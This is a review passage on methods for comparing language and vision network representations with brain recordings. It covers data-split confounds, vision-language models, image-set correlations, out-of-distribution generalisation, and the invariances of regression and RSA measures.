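A feature that counts words may, however, predict a response to meaning, because the original study of the Fedorenko recordings found that activity rose from word to word as readers built up the meaning of a sentence. The comparison also favours simple features because the datasets are small. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations, and the larger Pereira experiment has only 384 sentences for estimating their weights. The model may therefore contain relevant information that cannot be detected with so few sentences.

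In their reanalysis, Hadidi and colleagues also tested whether models that are better at predicting the next word are better at predicting brain responses. With contiguous splits, the two were correlated only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which do badly at both. Among models that process words in context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets, whichever method they used to summarise the words in a sentence.

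Models such as GPT-2 read only from left to right, while models such as BERT use the words on both sides. The apparent difference between the two kinds in brain prediction came largely from how researchers summarized each sentence's activations. When Hadidi and colleagues represented each Pereira sentence by its last token, the left-to-right models did significantly better in 51% of pairings. When they averaged or added up all the tokens, the figure was below 10%.

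### Word meaning or syntax?

Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a sentence make a language model's representations match brain responses. Using the Pereira data, they changed the sentences given to the model but kept the brain responses to the original sentences. Changing the content words reduced how well GPT-2 XL predicted those responses much more than changing the word order or the small grammatical words did. They concluded that the similarity comes mainly from word meaning rather than syntax. Similarly, scrambling the captions of photographs hardly changed how well the captions matched visual cortex.

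Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, arguing that these let the training data cover more topics. Under contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that word rate and position accounted for about 55% of what static word embeddings explained. They also made a representation of syntax by averaging over sentences with the same structure but different content words, and for this the share was above 80%. Word meaning has more left over than syntax, which agrees with Kauf and colleagues' ordering. But both overlap so much with word rate and position that Hadidi and colleagues consider this dataset unsuitable for separating them.

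In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) compared the scores of 19 language models before and after setting their position information to zero, using one of the Pereira experiments, with 243 sentences and six people. The scores, expressed as a fraction of the noise ceiling, fell by as much as 0.4. Left-to-right models lost more than models like BERT, which can partly infer word order from the context on both sides.

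Parra interprets the drop as a sign that structural information matters. This may be right, but sentence length could also explain the drop. For the left-to-right models, Parra averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, and the average of the first 20 position codes differs from the average of the first ten. Removing the codes would therefore also remove information about length, which Feghhi and colleagues found particularly important in the experiment with 243 sentences. The models had also learned to work with position codes, so removing them may have damaged everything else the models compute.

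Parra's other control was a set of similar transformers trained on proteins instead of text. These did not match the brain responses, so being a trained transformer is not enough to produce a match. This control is fairly easy to beat, though, since a model trained on amino acid sequences presumably has no useful way to represent English words.

### What holds up in larger datasets

Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) accepted the criticism of shuffled splits in a signed review of Hadidi and colleagues' preprint, but warned against extending it to the whole field. Many groups had always used contiguous splits or tested on entirely new stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree in their final paper, where they report that only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had used shuffled splits.

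Nastase also points out that researchers have controlled for simple properties of speech since at least 2016, when Huth and colleagues included the rates of words and speech sounds alongside their measures of meaning. Nastase's group puts such features in a separate band of a banded ridge regression. Controls for position in a story are rarer. In 2023, Antonello and colleagues found a signal that depended on position in the first 100 seconds of stories, and removed those 100 seconds from their test data.

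The correlation between brain fit and next-word prediction has better support outside the three disputed datasets. Nastase cites a 2022 study by Caucheteux and King, which found it in fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, using contiguous splits. Antonello and Huth also found it, in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories, but they deny that shared prediction is the reason for it. Caucheteux and King also found that, as training continues, a model's brain fit can stop tracking how well it predicts the next word. This is easier to explain if the two depend on overlapping features than if they are the same thing.

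Some results hold even in the disputed data. Models that process words in context predicted brain responses better than static word embeddings did in all three datasets. The middle layers of GPT-2 XL did best on the Pereira passages, and Toneva and Wehbe had also found that middle layers did best, using other models and another text. But adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved the prediction in only about 3% of the Pereira voxels and 5% of the Fedorenko electrodes.

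The choice of voxels may have contributed to that low figure. Hadidi and colleagues, like Schrimpf and colleagues before them, used only voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonsense words. Nastase objects that this favours voxels with a uniformly strong response to any sentence, while an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. Voxels outside this set might leave more for a language model to explain. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

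### Zero out of 146

A much harsher verdict comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* Jia reanalysed recordings from people listening to speech or watching films, two sets from electrodes in or on the brain and one from MEG. The six language models ranged from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. To count as aligned, a model's features had to meet four conditions:

1. They predicted held-out responses better than simple features and better than every one of a set of controls.
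2. They related to different recording sites in the same pattern as the sites related to one another.
3. Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, specifically harmed the prediction of matching brain responses.
4. Their score was high enough relative to the agreement between repeated brain recordings.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. Jia also checked that the procedure could detect an effect when one was present. It detected word onsets and speech loudness in some of the recordings, and a simulated signal passed all four tests.

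The first condition bears most directly on encoding scores, and it is very hard to meet because the real features had to beat the best of eight kinds of control. If the real features and the eight controls were all equally good, the real features would win only one time in nine. Some controls also keep much of the model's information about language, such as the one that shuffles the layer labels and the one that restarts the model's context at each sentence. If a different layer predicts the brain better, that casts doubt on a claim about a particular layer, but it hardly shows that the model has nothing in common with the brain. Jia concedes that severe controls can absorb genuine language-related structure.

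The raw scores suggest a second reason for caution. Only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons had a correlation above zero, so in most cases the model features did not predict the recordings, and there was no predictive success for a control to explain. This may be due to the small language models, but it could also be due to the processing of the recordings or the fitted regressions. The checks with word onsets and loudness show that the recordings contained signals related to speech, but not that this analysis could detect word meaning.

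Jia worked alone from files that were already processed and extracted no new features from the models, so any error in those files would affect many comparisons at once. The 146 comparisons are also not separate pieces of evidence, since 134 of them come from the MEG dataset, which covers 11 people. The study is useful for showing that lenient criteria produce apparent successes in the same data. Jia makes no general claim about language models and brains, and the study would be a poor basis for one.

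### Do images change how a model represents text?

People learn many words together with the things they see, so a model trained on images and text might represent sentences more like people do. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with three pairs of models in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* Each pair had a text-only language model and a vision-language model built from it: Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL, and Mistral and Idefics2. All six received only text as input.

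The human data came from 52 adults who read 148 sentences from five science and technology articles in an fMRI scanner with eye tracking. Wu and colleagues used a model's attention from each word to each earlier word in the sentence, rather than ordinary embeddings, to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back between the same two words. They also used it to predict the fMRI response five seconds after such a jump. They always tested on an article left out of the fitting, so neighbouring sentences were never split between the fitting and test data.

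The models in each pair predicted fMRI responses equally well over the whole cortex. The largest average difference was 0.0014 on a scale close to that of a correlation, and all three differences were statistically within the 0.01 margin Wu and colleagues had set for calling two models equivalent. A check with ordinary embeddings gave the same result. However, an average over the whole cortex and all sentences can hide an effect limited to certain regions or sentences.

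Wu and colleagues therefore scored each sentence by how strongly people associate its words with sight, using published ratings. For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the vision-language model improved relative to its language-only partner as sentences became more visual. The effect was small, accounting for 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences. These two vision-language models also predicted the backward eye movements better than their partners did. Idefics2 showed neither advantage over Mistral. Its developers had adjusted the original language model only slightly, and its sentence embeddings had stayed very close to Mistral's.

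We would expect the gain for visual sentences if images had added something to how the models represent visual words. But Wu and colleagues caution that the vision-language models also trained on 225 billion to 1.4 trillion additional tokens, many of them text. The extra text could explain why these models predicted eye movements better. It less obviously explains why their advantage grows with how visual a sentence is, though that effect was not significant in a smaller pair of Qwen2 models.

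### Single concepts in sentences and pictures

Studies of single words have given conflicting results on whether vision-language models match brain responses better than language-only models. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, used brain responses to isolated nouns and found that language-only models did better than models trained like CLIP, even for concrete nouns. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, reported an advantage for vision-language models. They suggest that a noun on its own may not prompt people to draw on visual knowledge.

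The data came from 16 people who thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird", while seeing the word in six different sentences or beside six different pictures. The study used RSA to compare ten models with the left-hemisphere language network and a network of visual areas. When people saw pictures, the vision-language models that also received the pictures matched both networks better than their text-only counterparts did, which is unsurprising given the extra information.

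Removing the pictures from the models' input made the comparison fairer. CLIP, VisualBERT and LLaVA then matched the brain much less well, so much of their advantage had come from the pictures. LXMERT and Idefics2 lost little, and LXMERT, an older model that combines text with objects detected in an image, had the best match of all. Training on images had apparently changed how some of these models represent the words themselves.

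The differences were less consistent for sentences. In the language network, VisualBERT reached a correlation of 0.10 and LXMERT 0.08, both significantly higher than BERT's. LLaVA and Idefics2 did not differ significantly from the language models they were built on. GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, did not differ significantly from CLIP, LXMERT, Idefics2 or Mistral. The advantage of vision-language models for sentences comes mainly from two older models, which differ from BERT in other ways besides their exposure to images. The lack of a significant difference between Idefics2 and Mistral agrees with what Wu and colleagues found in natural reading.

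Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used the same experiment to look for brain areas that respond to a concept in any format. They included a third condition, in which the word appeared in a cloud of related words. For each voxel, they listed its average response to the 180 concepts in sentences (S), pictures (P) and word clouds (W), and computed

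consistency = [r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(P, W)] / 3

where r is the correlation between two lists. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats has a high consistency.

Across 360 areas of the cortex, consistency correlated with how well 15 language and vision-language models predicted the responses, at 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. The trend remained after adjusting for noise, so cleaner signals in some areas do not fully explain it. For pictures, the correlation was only 0.17, because vision-language models also predicted visual areas that respond to how a picture looks, whatever concept it shows.

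One of the most consistent regions lies on the underside of the brain, next to areas for high-level vision. In this region, the models predicted more consistent voxels better, but a voxel's preference for sentences over nonsense words made no difference to how well they predicted it. A good score for a language model can therefore reflect concepts that the brain also represents when no sentence is present. The instructions may have strengthened this effect, because they asked participants to think about the meaning of each concept, and someone who does that while reading "bird" may well picture one.

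Ryskina and colleagues found no clear benefit from image training when the models received only text. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL matched these regions about as well as the language models they came from. The earlier Swin result is consistent with this. Swin never learned from text, yet it came close to a language model in predicting language cortex when given pictures of a sentence's content words. Much of the prediction score in language cortex must therefore depend on which things a sentence mentions, and a model can learn to represent those from either text or images.

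## Can the choice of images produce a high score without shared features?

A network can predict a brain response well without sharing any features with the brain, if its features and the brain's tend to occur in the same photographs. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't rule this out, because they usually come from the same collection as the training photographs and contain the same correlations. When researchers test encoding models on other kinds of pictures, scores usually fall substantially, though not to zero, and some networks change rank.

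### A horizon line and an outdoor scene

Imagine a voxel that responds to a horizon line and to nothing else, and a network that encodes only whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene. In 100 photographs, the two properties might occur together like this:

| | Horizon line | No horizon line |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scene | 45 | 5 |
| Indoor scene | 5 | 45 |

The properties agree in 90 photographs. When two yes-or-no properties each occur in half the photographs, their correlation is the share of photographs in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The network therefore explains 64% of the variance in the voxel's response, although no part of it detects lines. In a new set with 25 photographs in each cell of the table, the properties agree in half of them and the correlation is zero.

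Noise makes the problem harder to notice. In a noise-free voxel, a network that detected horizon lines would reach a correlation of 1, well above the other network's 0.8. In a typical NSD voxel, noise would reduce the two scores to about 0.41 and 0.33. Someone who had tested only the second network would probably consider 0.33 a good score.

Two features of real photographs rarely correlate as strongly as in this example, but an encoding model can combine many weak, coincidental correlations. If nine network features are uncorrelated with one another and each correlates at 0.27 with a voxel's response, their best weighted sum correlates with the response at √(9 × 0.27²), or 0.81.

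### Which features go together in photographs

*Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* reports a similar real case. The researchers described natural photographs by the amount of fine and coarse detail at each orientation, by the distance to the main objects, and by the categories of things in the scene. They then used each description to predict responses in four people's scene-selective areas. All three descriptions predicted the responses, and most of the variance that any one explained was also explained by the other two. Only the categories explained variance that the other two did not.

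Fine horizontal detail correlated at 0.27 with the label "sky". It also correlated with large distances, possibly because distant views contain a thin horizon line. The average correlation between features across the three descriptions was only 0.11, but a simulation showed why such weak correlations mattered. When the researchers gave simulated voxels largely random preferences, each description explained some variance of its own. With the real voxels' preferences, the descriptions again explained mostly the same variance, because scene areas respond most to the features that correlate with each other.

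Some features occur together in an image set because of how the images were chosen, not because they usually occur together in the world. Of the 62 photographs that contained fruit or vegetables, 32 were close-ups from less than two feet away, though people don't usually see fruit that way. In the same data, V1 appeared to respond more strongly to fruit and vegetables, which the researchers attribute to the amount of contrast and detail in those pictures.

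Larger collections reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart, 2026) used three people's brain responses to 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of object, together with ratings of 15 properties such as animacy, size and heaviness. Many of these properties were strongly correlated, and each predicted some of the response in high-level visual cortex. To separate them, the researchers added each property to every possible combination of the other 14 and averaged the improvement in prediction. In face and body areas, whether an object can move added considerably more than whether it is animate, and no property added the most in every area. A study that tested only animacy would have found a good score and could easily have credited the wrong property.

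### About forty kinds of picture

NSD has many photographs but limited variety. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) mapped the photographs using CLIP's embeddings of their captions and found about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs. For individual test photographs, the researchers also found training photographs that closely resembled them in layout and subject.

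Forty is a rough count that they chose by looking at the map. The map was also bound to bring out groups that people can name, because it was made from caption embeddings. The overlap between training and test photographs is better supported, because a separate measure of visual similarity confirmed it.

Clusters can raise an encoding score. If differences between clusters account for 60% of the variance that a model could explain in a voxel, a network that identifies only the cluster can reach √0.6, or 77%, of the highest possible correlation. It could recognise a cluster of giraffe images by the animal, its spotted texture or the dry grass around it, without distinguishing one giraffe from another. As Bavaresco and colleagues argue, the category preferences of high-level visual areas help explain why captions predict their responses. But captions are also unusually well suited to a collection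 whose clusters have one-word names.

Shirakawa and colleagues studied a different task, reconstructing pictures from brain activity. The methods they examined first use regression to predict CLIP features from voxels, then give those features to an image generator. To test whether the regression could handle new kinds of pictures, they removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and predicted the features of its photographs. Often, none of the predictions for a removed cluster matched it, even though guessing would succeed one time in 40. A control regression trained on the same number of photographs, but with every cluster represented, did much better.

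### What the proof means for encoding models

A short proof explains part of this failure. If yᵢ is the list of features of training photograph i, the features that ridge regression predicts from a new pattern of brain activity are

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

where the numbers mᵢ depend on the brain activity. This follows from the ridge solution given earlier, with brain activity as the input and network features as the target. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training photographs' features. If those were (1, 0, 0) for giraffes and (0, 1, 0) for tennis, no weighted sum could have anything but zero in third place. A third feature that stands for skiing would be out of reach, whatever the person in the scanner saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding more kinds of training example cured it, while a large number of examples of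 the same few kinds did not.

In an encoding model, the inputs and outputs change places. The target is now a single voxel's response, and a weighted sum of training responses can take any value, so the limit on outputs does no harm to any one voxel. A related limit applies to the weights. The ridge solution can also be written as

β̂ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the list of network activations for training photograph i, after subtracting the means, and the numbers aᵢ depend on the voxel's responses. A feature that never varied in the training photographs gets a weight of zero. If no training photograph shows skiing, the encoding model ignores the network's skiing feature, even if the voxel responds strongly to skiers.

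The clusters and the overlap between training and test photographs therefore matter for encoding scores too, but the problems with image generators do not. One such problem involved a published method that generated five pictures and kept the one most like the original. Using that procedure, Shirakawa and colleagues got convincing pictures even from shuffled brain data.

### Pictures unlike those used for fitting

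In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested how far encoding models generalise, using 38 networks and V4 recordings from three monkeys. They fitted the models to grey pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, then predicted responses to synthetic patterns of curves and textures with no nameable objects. An earlier study had used AlexNet to help design these patterns to drive particular neurons strongly.

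Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on new pictures of objects, but from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic patterns. The drop varied widely across neurons. With ResNet-50, 85% of neurons had a correlation above 0.6 for the objects. For the patterns, 38% did, and 40% were below 0.4. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the analysis included only neurons that responded consistently when the same image was repeated.

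Prediction can also get worse on less unusual images. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used 8,233 natural images and recordings from seven monkeys, mostly from IT. They held out, for example, the quarter of the images with the most saturated colours and fitted the encoding models to the rest. They did the same for hue, contrast, brightness and colour temperature. Across eight networks, the models explained 20% to 66% as much variance in responses to the held-out images as in responses to randomly chosen test images, which means the correlations were 45% to 81% as high. Scores also tended to be lower when the test images were further from their nearest training image, as measured by a network's features.

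*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) presents the human counterpart, NSD-synthetic, recorded from the eight people who took part in NSD. Its 284 images include noise, spiral gratings, single words, line drawings and upside-down scenes. Encoding models fitted to NSD photographs predicted responses to these images less well than responses to other NSD photographs, even relative to the noise ceiling. A model based on a vision transformer accounted for 40% of the explainable variance for altered scenes such as line drawings, but only 13% for spiral gratings.

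A small part of the gap came from fitting and testing the models on data from the same scanning sessions. When Gifford and colleagues fitted the models on some sessions and tested them on others, the ordinary NSD score fell by 6.5 percentage points and the synthetic score hardly changed. Responses recorded in the same session evidently share something besides the images, much as responses to neighbouring sentences do in language experiments.

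They also ran a test with photographs alone. They divided the NSD photographs into 15 clusters by the brain responses they evoked, and held out photographs from the most distant cluster. Scores fell between those for ordinary test photographs and those for synthetic images. Some of that drop may have occurred because photographs in one cluster evoke similar responses. This leaves less variation to predict, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The same effect could also have influenced the tests with saturated colours.

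### Missing features or wrong weights?

A network can score lower on unusual pictures even if it has the brain's features. Suppose a second network encodes both horizon lines and outdoor scenes, and the two always occur together in the training photographs. Ridge regression then gives them equal weight, because nothing in the training data separates them. In a new set where they agree half the time, the prediction correlates at 0.71 with the horizon voxel. Refitting the weights on the new set would bring the score back to 1, while the network that encodes only outdoor scenes would stay at zero.

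Ren and Bashivan refitted ResNet-50 on the synthetic patterns. It predicted responses to other synthetic patterns better than before, so the network contained useful information that the first set of weights had not used. But the new weights barely predicted responses to the pictures of objects, so neither fit seems to give a general description of what the neurons respond to. The synthetic patterns may also have varied too little in the ways that matter for objects, which would leave the corresponding weights poorly estimated.

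Ordinary tests can also give a misleading comparison of layers. For many of these neurons, an early layer of ResNet-50 predicted responses to the objects almost as well as the best layer, but later layers often did substantially better on the synthetic patterns. The early layer's simple features could apparently substitute for more complex ones as long as the pictures came from the same collection.

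### Do the rankings change?

In Ren and Bashivan's comparison, networks that predicted brain responses to objects well also tended to do so for synthetic patterns, with some exceptions. The five networks that did best on the patterns had all learned to resist tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes. For objects, a ResNet-50 trained without labels by the MoCo method did no better than one trained with labels, but it did clearly better on the patterns.

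Gifford and colleagues found the same reversal between MoCo and labels in people. The table gives the largest differences in explainable variance for their two comparisons.

| Networks | NSD photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet better in lower-level areas, transformer in higher-level ones, by up to 10 points | Transformer better in both, by up to 25 points |
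| ResNet-50 trained with labels and with MoCo | Labels better in higher-level areas, MoCo in lower-level ones, by up to 5 points | MoCo better in both, by up to 10 points |

Gifford and colleagues suggest that MoCo may have an advantage because its training includes grey and blurred copies of photographs, which are closer to synthetic images. This can't be the full explanation, because SimCLR also learns from altered copies and did not gain in the same way in Ren and Bashivan's data.

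*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, a conference abstract by Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), reports another result that depends on the choice of images. Among 70 networks trained on ImageNet, those that recognised unusual images better than their ordinary accuracy would suggest were more similar to higher visual areas when the brain responses were to synthetic images, but not when they were to natural images.

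Models can also keep the same ranking when their scores drop sharply. In *VIBE* (2025), a complex model that predicts brain responses to video scored 0.32 on a familiar series but 0.21 on unfamiliar kinds of film. A plain ridge regression fell from 0.20 to 0.09, so the gap stayed at about 0.12.

There is much less evidence on whether language makes a difference. In Ren and Bashivan's study, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 outscored its CLIP-trained counterpart on both kinds of picture. In the study by Madan and colleagues, CLIP lost accuracy on every attribute, as the other models did, although it had the smallest single drop, for images with a high colour temperature. Neither comparison matched the training images, so neither isolates the effect of captions. Both of Gifford and colleagues' comparisons use vision-only networks.

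All three studies used features computed from images, so they give no result for text-only language models. Such a model would probably do badly on NSD-synthetic because 112 of the 284 images are spiral gratings, and an ordinary caption would describe most of them in the same words. The line drawings and upside-down scenes would be more informative, because a caption such as "a street with cars" fits the photograph and the drawing equally well, and the model would predict the same response to both. But there are only four of each, and Gifford and colleagues caution that most of the synthetic images drive high-level visual cortex weakly. The synthetic images were also not designed to separate text from vision, unlike images built to make particular models disagree.

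### Are natural photographs a fair test?

One reply is that natural images matter most, because human vision developed among natural scenes and most vision networks are trained and used on photographs. Few people need to know how a network handles spiral gratings. Horizons are also linked with the outdoors in the real world, and both a brain and a network can use that link. Shirakawa and colleagues themselves regard natural images as essential for fitting models.

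This is a good defence of the score as a measure of practical correspondence, meaning how well a network's features can substitute for a region's responses to everyday pictures. A researcher choosing photographs for the next scan can reasonably rank networks by their scores.

A high score does not show that the network represents what the voxel responds to. In the first example, the score of 0.8 is correct and useful, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network detects horizon lines. Painting the horizon out of a beach photograph would change the voxel's response but not the network's activations. Most of the interesting claims about networks are about what they represent, including the claim that training on captions gives a network features that visual cortex also has.

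The reply also supports using natural images in general, but no single collection fully represents them. Giraffes and tennis matches are far more common in NSD than in most people's lives, and in Madan and colleagues' data, models fitted to natural images did poorly on other natural images with stronger colours. Researchers who want to use only photographs can still make the test harder by holding out whole clusters of images instead of random ones, which requires no new scans with NSD.

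## Can networks with different representations earn the same score?

Networks with different representations can earn the same score, even on well-chosen test photographs. A score based on a linear mapping doesn't depend on how a network spreads its features over its units, and it barely falls when the network has features the brain lacks. Other measures detect some of these differences, but they often rank the same networks in a different order.

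### What a linear mapping ignores

Suppose network A has one unit that responds only to faces, with activation f, and another that responds only to places, with activation p. Network B's two units have activations f + p and f − p, so neither responds to faces alone. Half the sum of B's activations is f, so a weighted sum of B's units predicts a face-selective voxel exactly as well as A's face unit does.

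The same holds for any invertible linear mix. If X is the table of A's activations and Q is an invertible matrix, B's table is XQ, and

(XQ)(Q⁻¹β) = Xβ

For every set of weights β for A, there is therefore a set for B that gives the same predictions. If there are more photographs than features, regression without a penalty finds matching weights for A and B, so both networks get the same score.

Ridge regression does distinguish between some of these mixes, because it favours directions in which the activations vary strongly. Suppose f and p are uncorrelated, each has a sum of squares of 100 over the training photographs, and a voxel responds to f + p. A penalty of 100 halves both of A's weights, and the predictions still correlate perfectly with the response. Network C has the same two units and contains the same information as A, but its face activations are only a tenth as large. The same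 penalty shrinks the face part of C's prediction to about 1% of its proper size, and the correlation falls to 0.72.

A stricter comparison pairs individual units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends this to networks of different sizes by letting a unit divide its match among several units in the other network. For A and B, the best pairing gives an average correlation of 0.71, whereas regression gives 1.

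The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) classifies measures by which changes to a representation leave their scores the same. The table does the same for four measures. Rotation here means turning the axes without stretching any direction.

| Change to the activations | Regression without penalty | Ridge regression | RSA with straight-line distances | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
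| Rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |
| Other invertible mix | No effect | Can change the score | Can change the score | Can change the score |
| Adding strong features the brain lacks | No effect, given enough photographs | Little effect, given enough photographs | Usually lowers the score | Usually lowers the score |

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that linear prediction is asymmetric, as the last row illustrates. If a network had A's two units and a thousand others that resembled nothing in the brain, it would still predict face and place voxels well. Only the reverse regression, from voxels to units, would reveal that the other units have no match. Chen and Bonner used this reverse regression to find that most dimensions of vision networks have no detectable match in visual cortex.

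Whether this tolerance is a fault depends on the claim being tested. A and B should score equally if the claim is that a network contains information about faces, but the score is no evidence that a network has a face unit.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows the brain's true design, so brain recordings cannot show whether the best-scoring network is the right one. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) replaced the brain with networks whose design was known. It treated the activity of up to 3,000 units from one layer of a network as the "recordings" and predicted it from six candidates: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, a vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different random starting weights. The simulated recordings contained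 no noise, so the test was much easier than one with real brain data.

With ridge regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the target was ResNet18, for example, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, and a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. With CKA, the measure that Shen and colleagues used, the correct architecture scored highest for every target, though some wrong candidates came close.

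Han and colleagues also tested whether scores can be used to distinguish convolution from attention, the operation at the core of transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none identical to the target. With regression, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of a large vision transformer. The target was harder to identify with pictures of textures and noise, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, than with pictures of objects, even when the target was an early layer.

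In their oddest result, AlexNet predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is loose because many of the brain recordings pool several neurons, and pooled responses may be easier to predict than those of single units. Still, it suggests that the best brain scores are already near the level where this method can no longer distinguish a correct model of the brain from an incorrect one.

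These results count mainly against claims about architecture. All the target networks had learned from ImageNet, and networks trained on similar photographs tend to acquire the same universal dimensions. Two architectures that have learned the same features should get similar scores, so a tie may accurately reflect the features they share.

### Same function, different representation

Two networks can also compute the same function with very different internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

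ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, ŷ the output, and h = W₁x the hidden layer that a researcher would compare with a brain. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden layer becomes Qh. The similarity between two inputs, hᵢᵀhⱼ, becomes hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ, which is guaranteed to be the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection. The network's behaviour therefore constrains the results of RSA very little. To show this, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which a plot of the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task of placing items in a hierarchy.

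If a network solves a task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible hidden activations and output weights, the task and training data completely determine how similarly it represents different inputs. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. Other solutions also carry information about the input that the task does not need, and the similarities between their representations can be almost anything.

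They then let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. On average, the predictions were only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function. The type of solution mattered much more. A network that had kept superfluous information about its input predicted others well, but task-specific networks predicted such a network badly because they had discarded that information. A layer of a vision network could likewise score well on brain data because it preserves a lot of information about the image, regardless of how the network uses it.

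The random drift is designed to reach solutions that ordinary training may never reach. When Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on handwritten digits, starting from small weights, it developed a task-specific representation. They could then reshape its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its label for any training image, but only with a special optimisation procedure. They also proved that, in linear networks, the need to tolerate random changes to the weights favours task-specific solutions, whereas the need to tolerate input noise or perform well on new data does not. If brains and trained networks both have to tolerate imprecise connections, their representations may vary less than the mathematics allows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the related argument that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly.

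### Important features with little variance

Features that a network relies on equally can explain very different shares of the variance in its activity. *Representation Biases* describes small networks that received 32 binary inputs and learned two tasks at once. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and computed each answer as a weighted sum of activity in the same layer. In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

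RSA then gives misleading results. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Even networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to one another.

One cause is the order of learning. Networks learn simple features first, and features learned earlier keep more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed this gap in variance. The other cause is that networks can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which produce patterns of activity that no linear mapping can convert into each other.

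If brain responses were made up the same way, a network that lacked the hard feature entirely could still explain 50 of the 55 percentage points that the two features account for together, or 91%. Researchers could easily miss such a small difference in benchmark scores. The opposite problem can occur with ridge regression, where a feature that the network shares with the brain may add little to its score if the feature accounts for little of the variance in the network's activations.

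The same bias can affect the noise ceiling when researchers estimate it by predicting one person's responses from another's. If two people compute a complex feature in incompatible ways, the feature counts as noise, and a network could reach the ceiling without having it. Nobody has shown that brains have the same imbalance as these small networks, but *Representation Biases* suggests that such an imbalance might explain why different architectures fit the brain about equally well, since the easiest features would dominate all of them.

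### Does a richer representation score higher by default?

The more directions a network's activations vary in, the better its chance of including those that matter to a voxel. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this richness by effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

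where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal component. Two components with equal variance give a value of 2. If one has 19 times the variance of the other, the value is 1.1.

Among 568 layers, mostly from ResNets trained on different tasks, those with higher effective dimensionality had better encoding scores for monkey IT cortex and for an object-selective region in people. The relationship also held among layers at the same depth, and within untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. It also appeared in representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't fit a regression, so the extra dimensions available to the regression don't fully explain it. The relationship was absent in monkey V1.

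Elmoznino and Bonner point out that a high-dimensional network should predict neural activity better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. By their account, then, a network doesn't have to resemble the brain closely to do well. But the extra dimensions are useful to the network, since networks with more of them were also better at learning new object categories from 50 examples each.

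Conwell's group found no such correlation in an early version of its 224-network study. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that this comparison mixed architectures, which can change effective dimensionality for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. The comparison also included variation across positions in the image, whereas their own measure first averaged each filter's response over the image. Including position weakened the relationship in their own data too.

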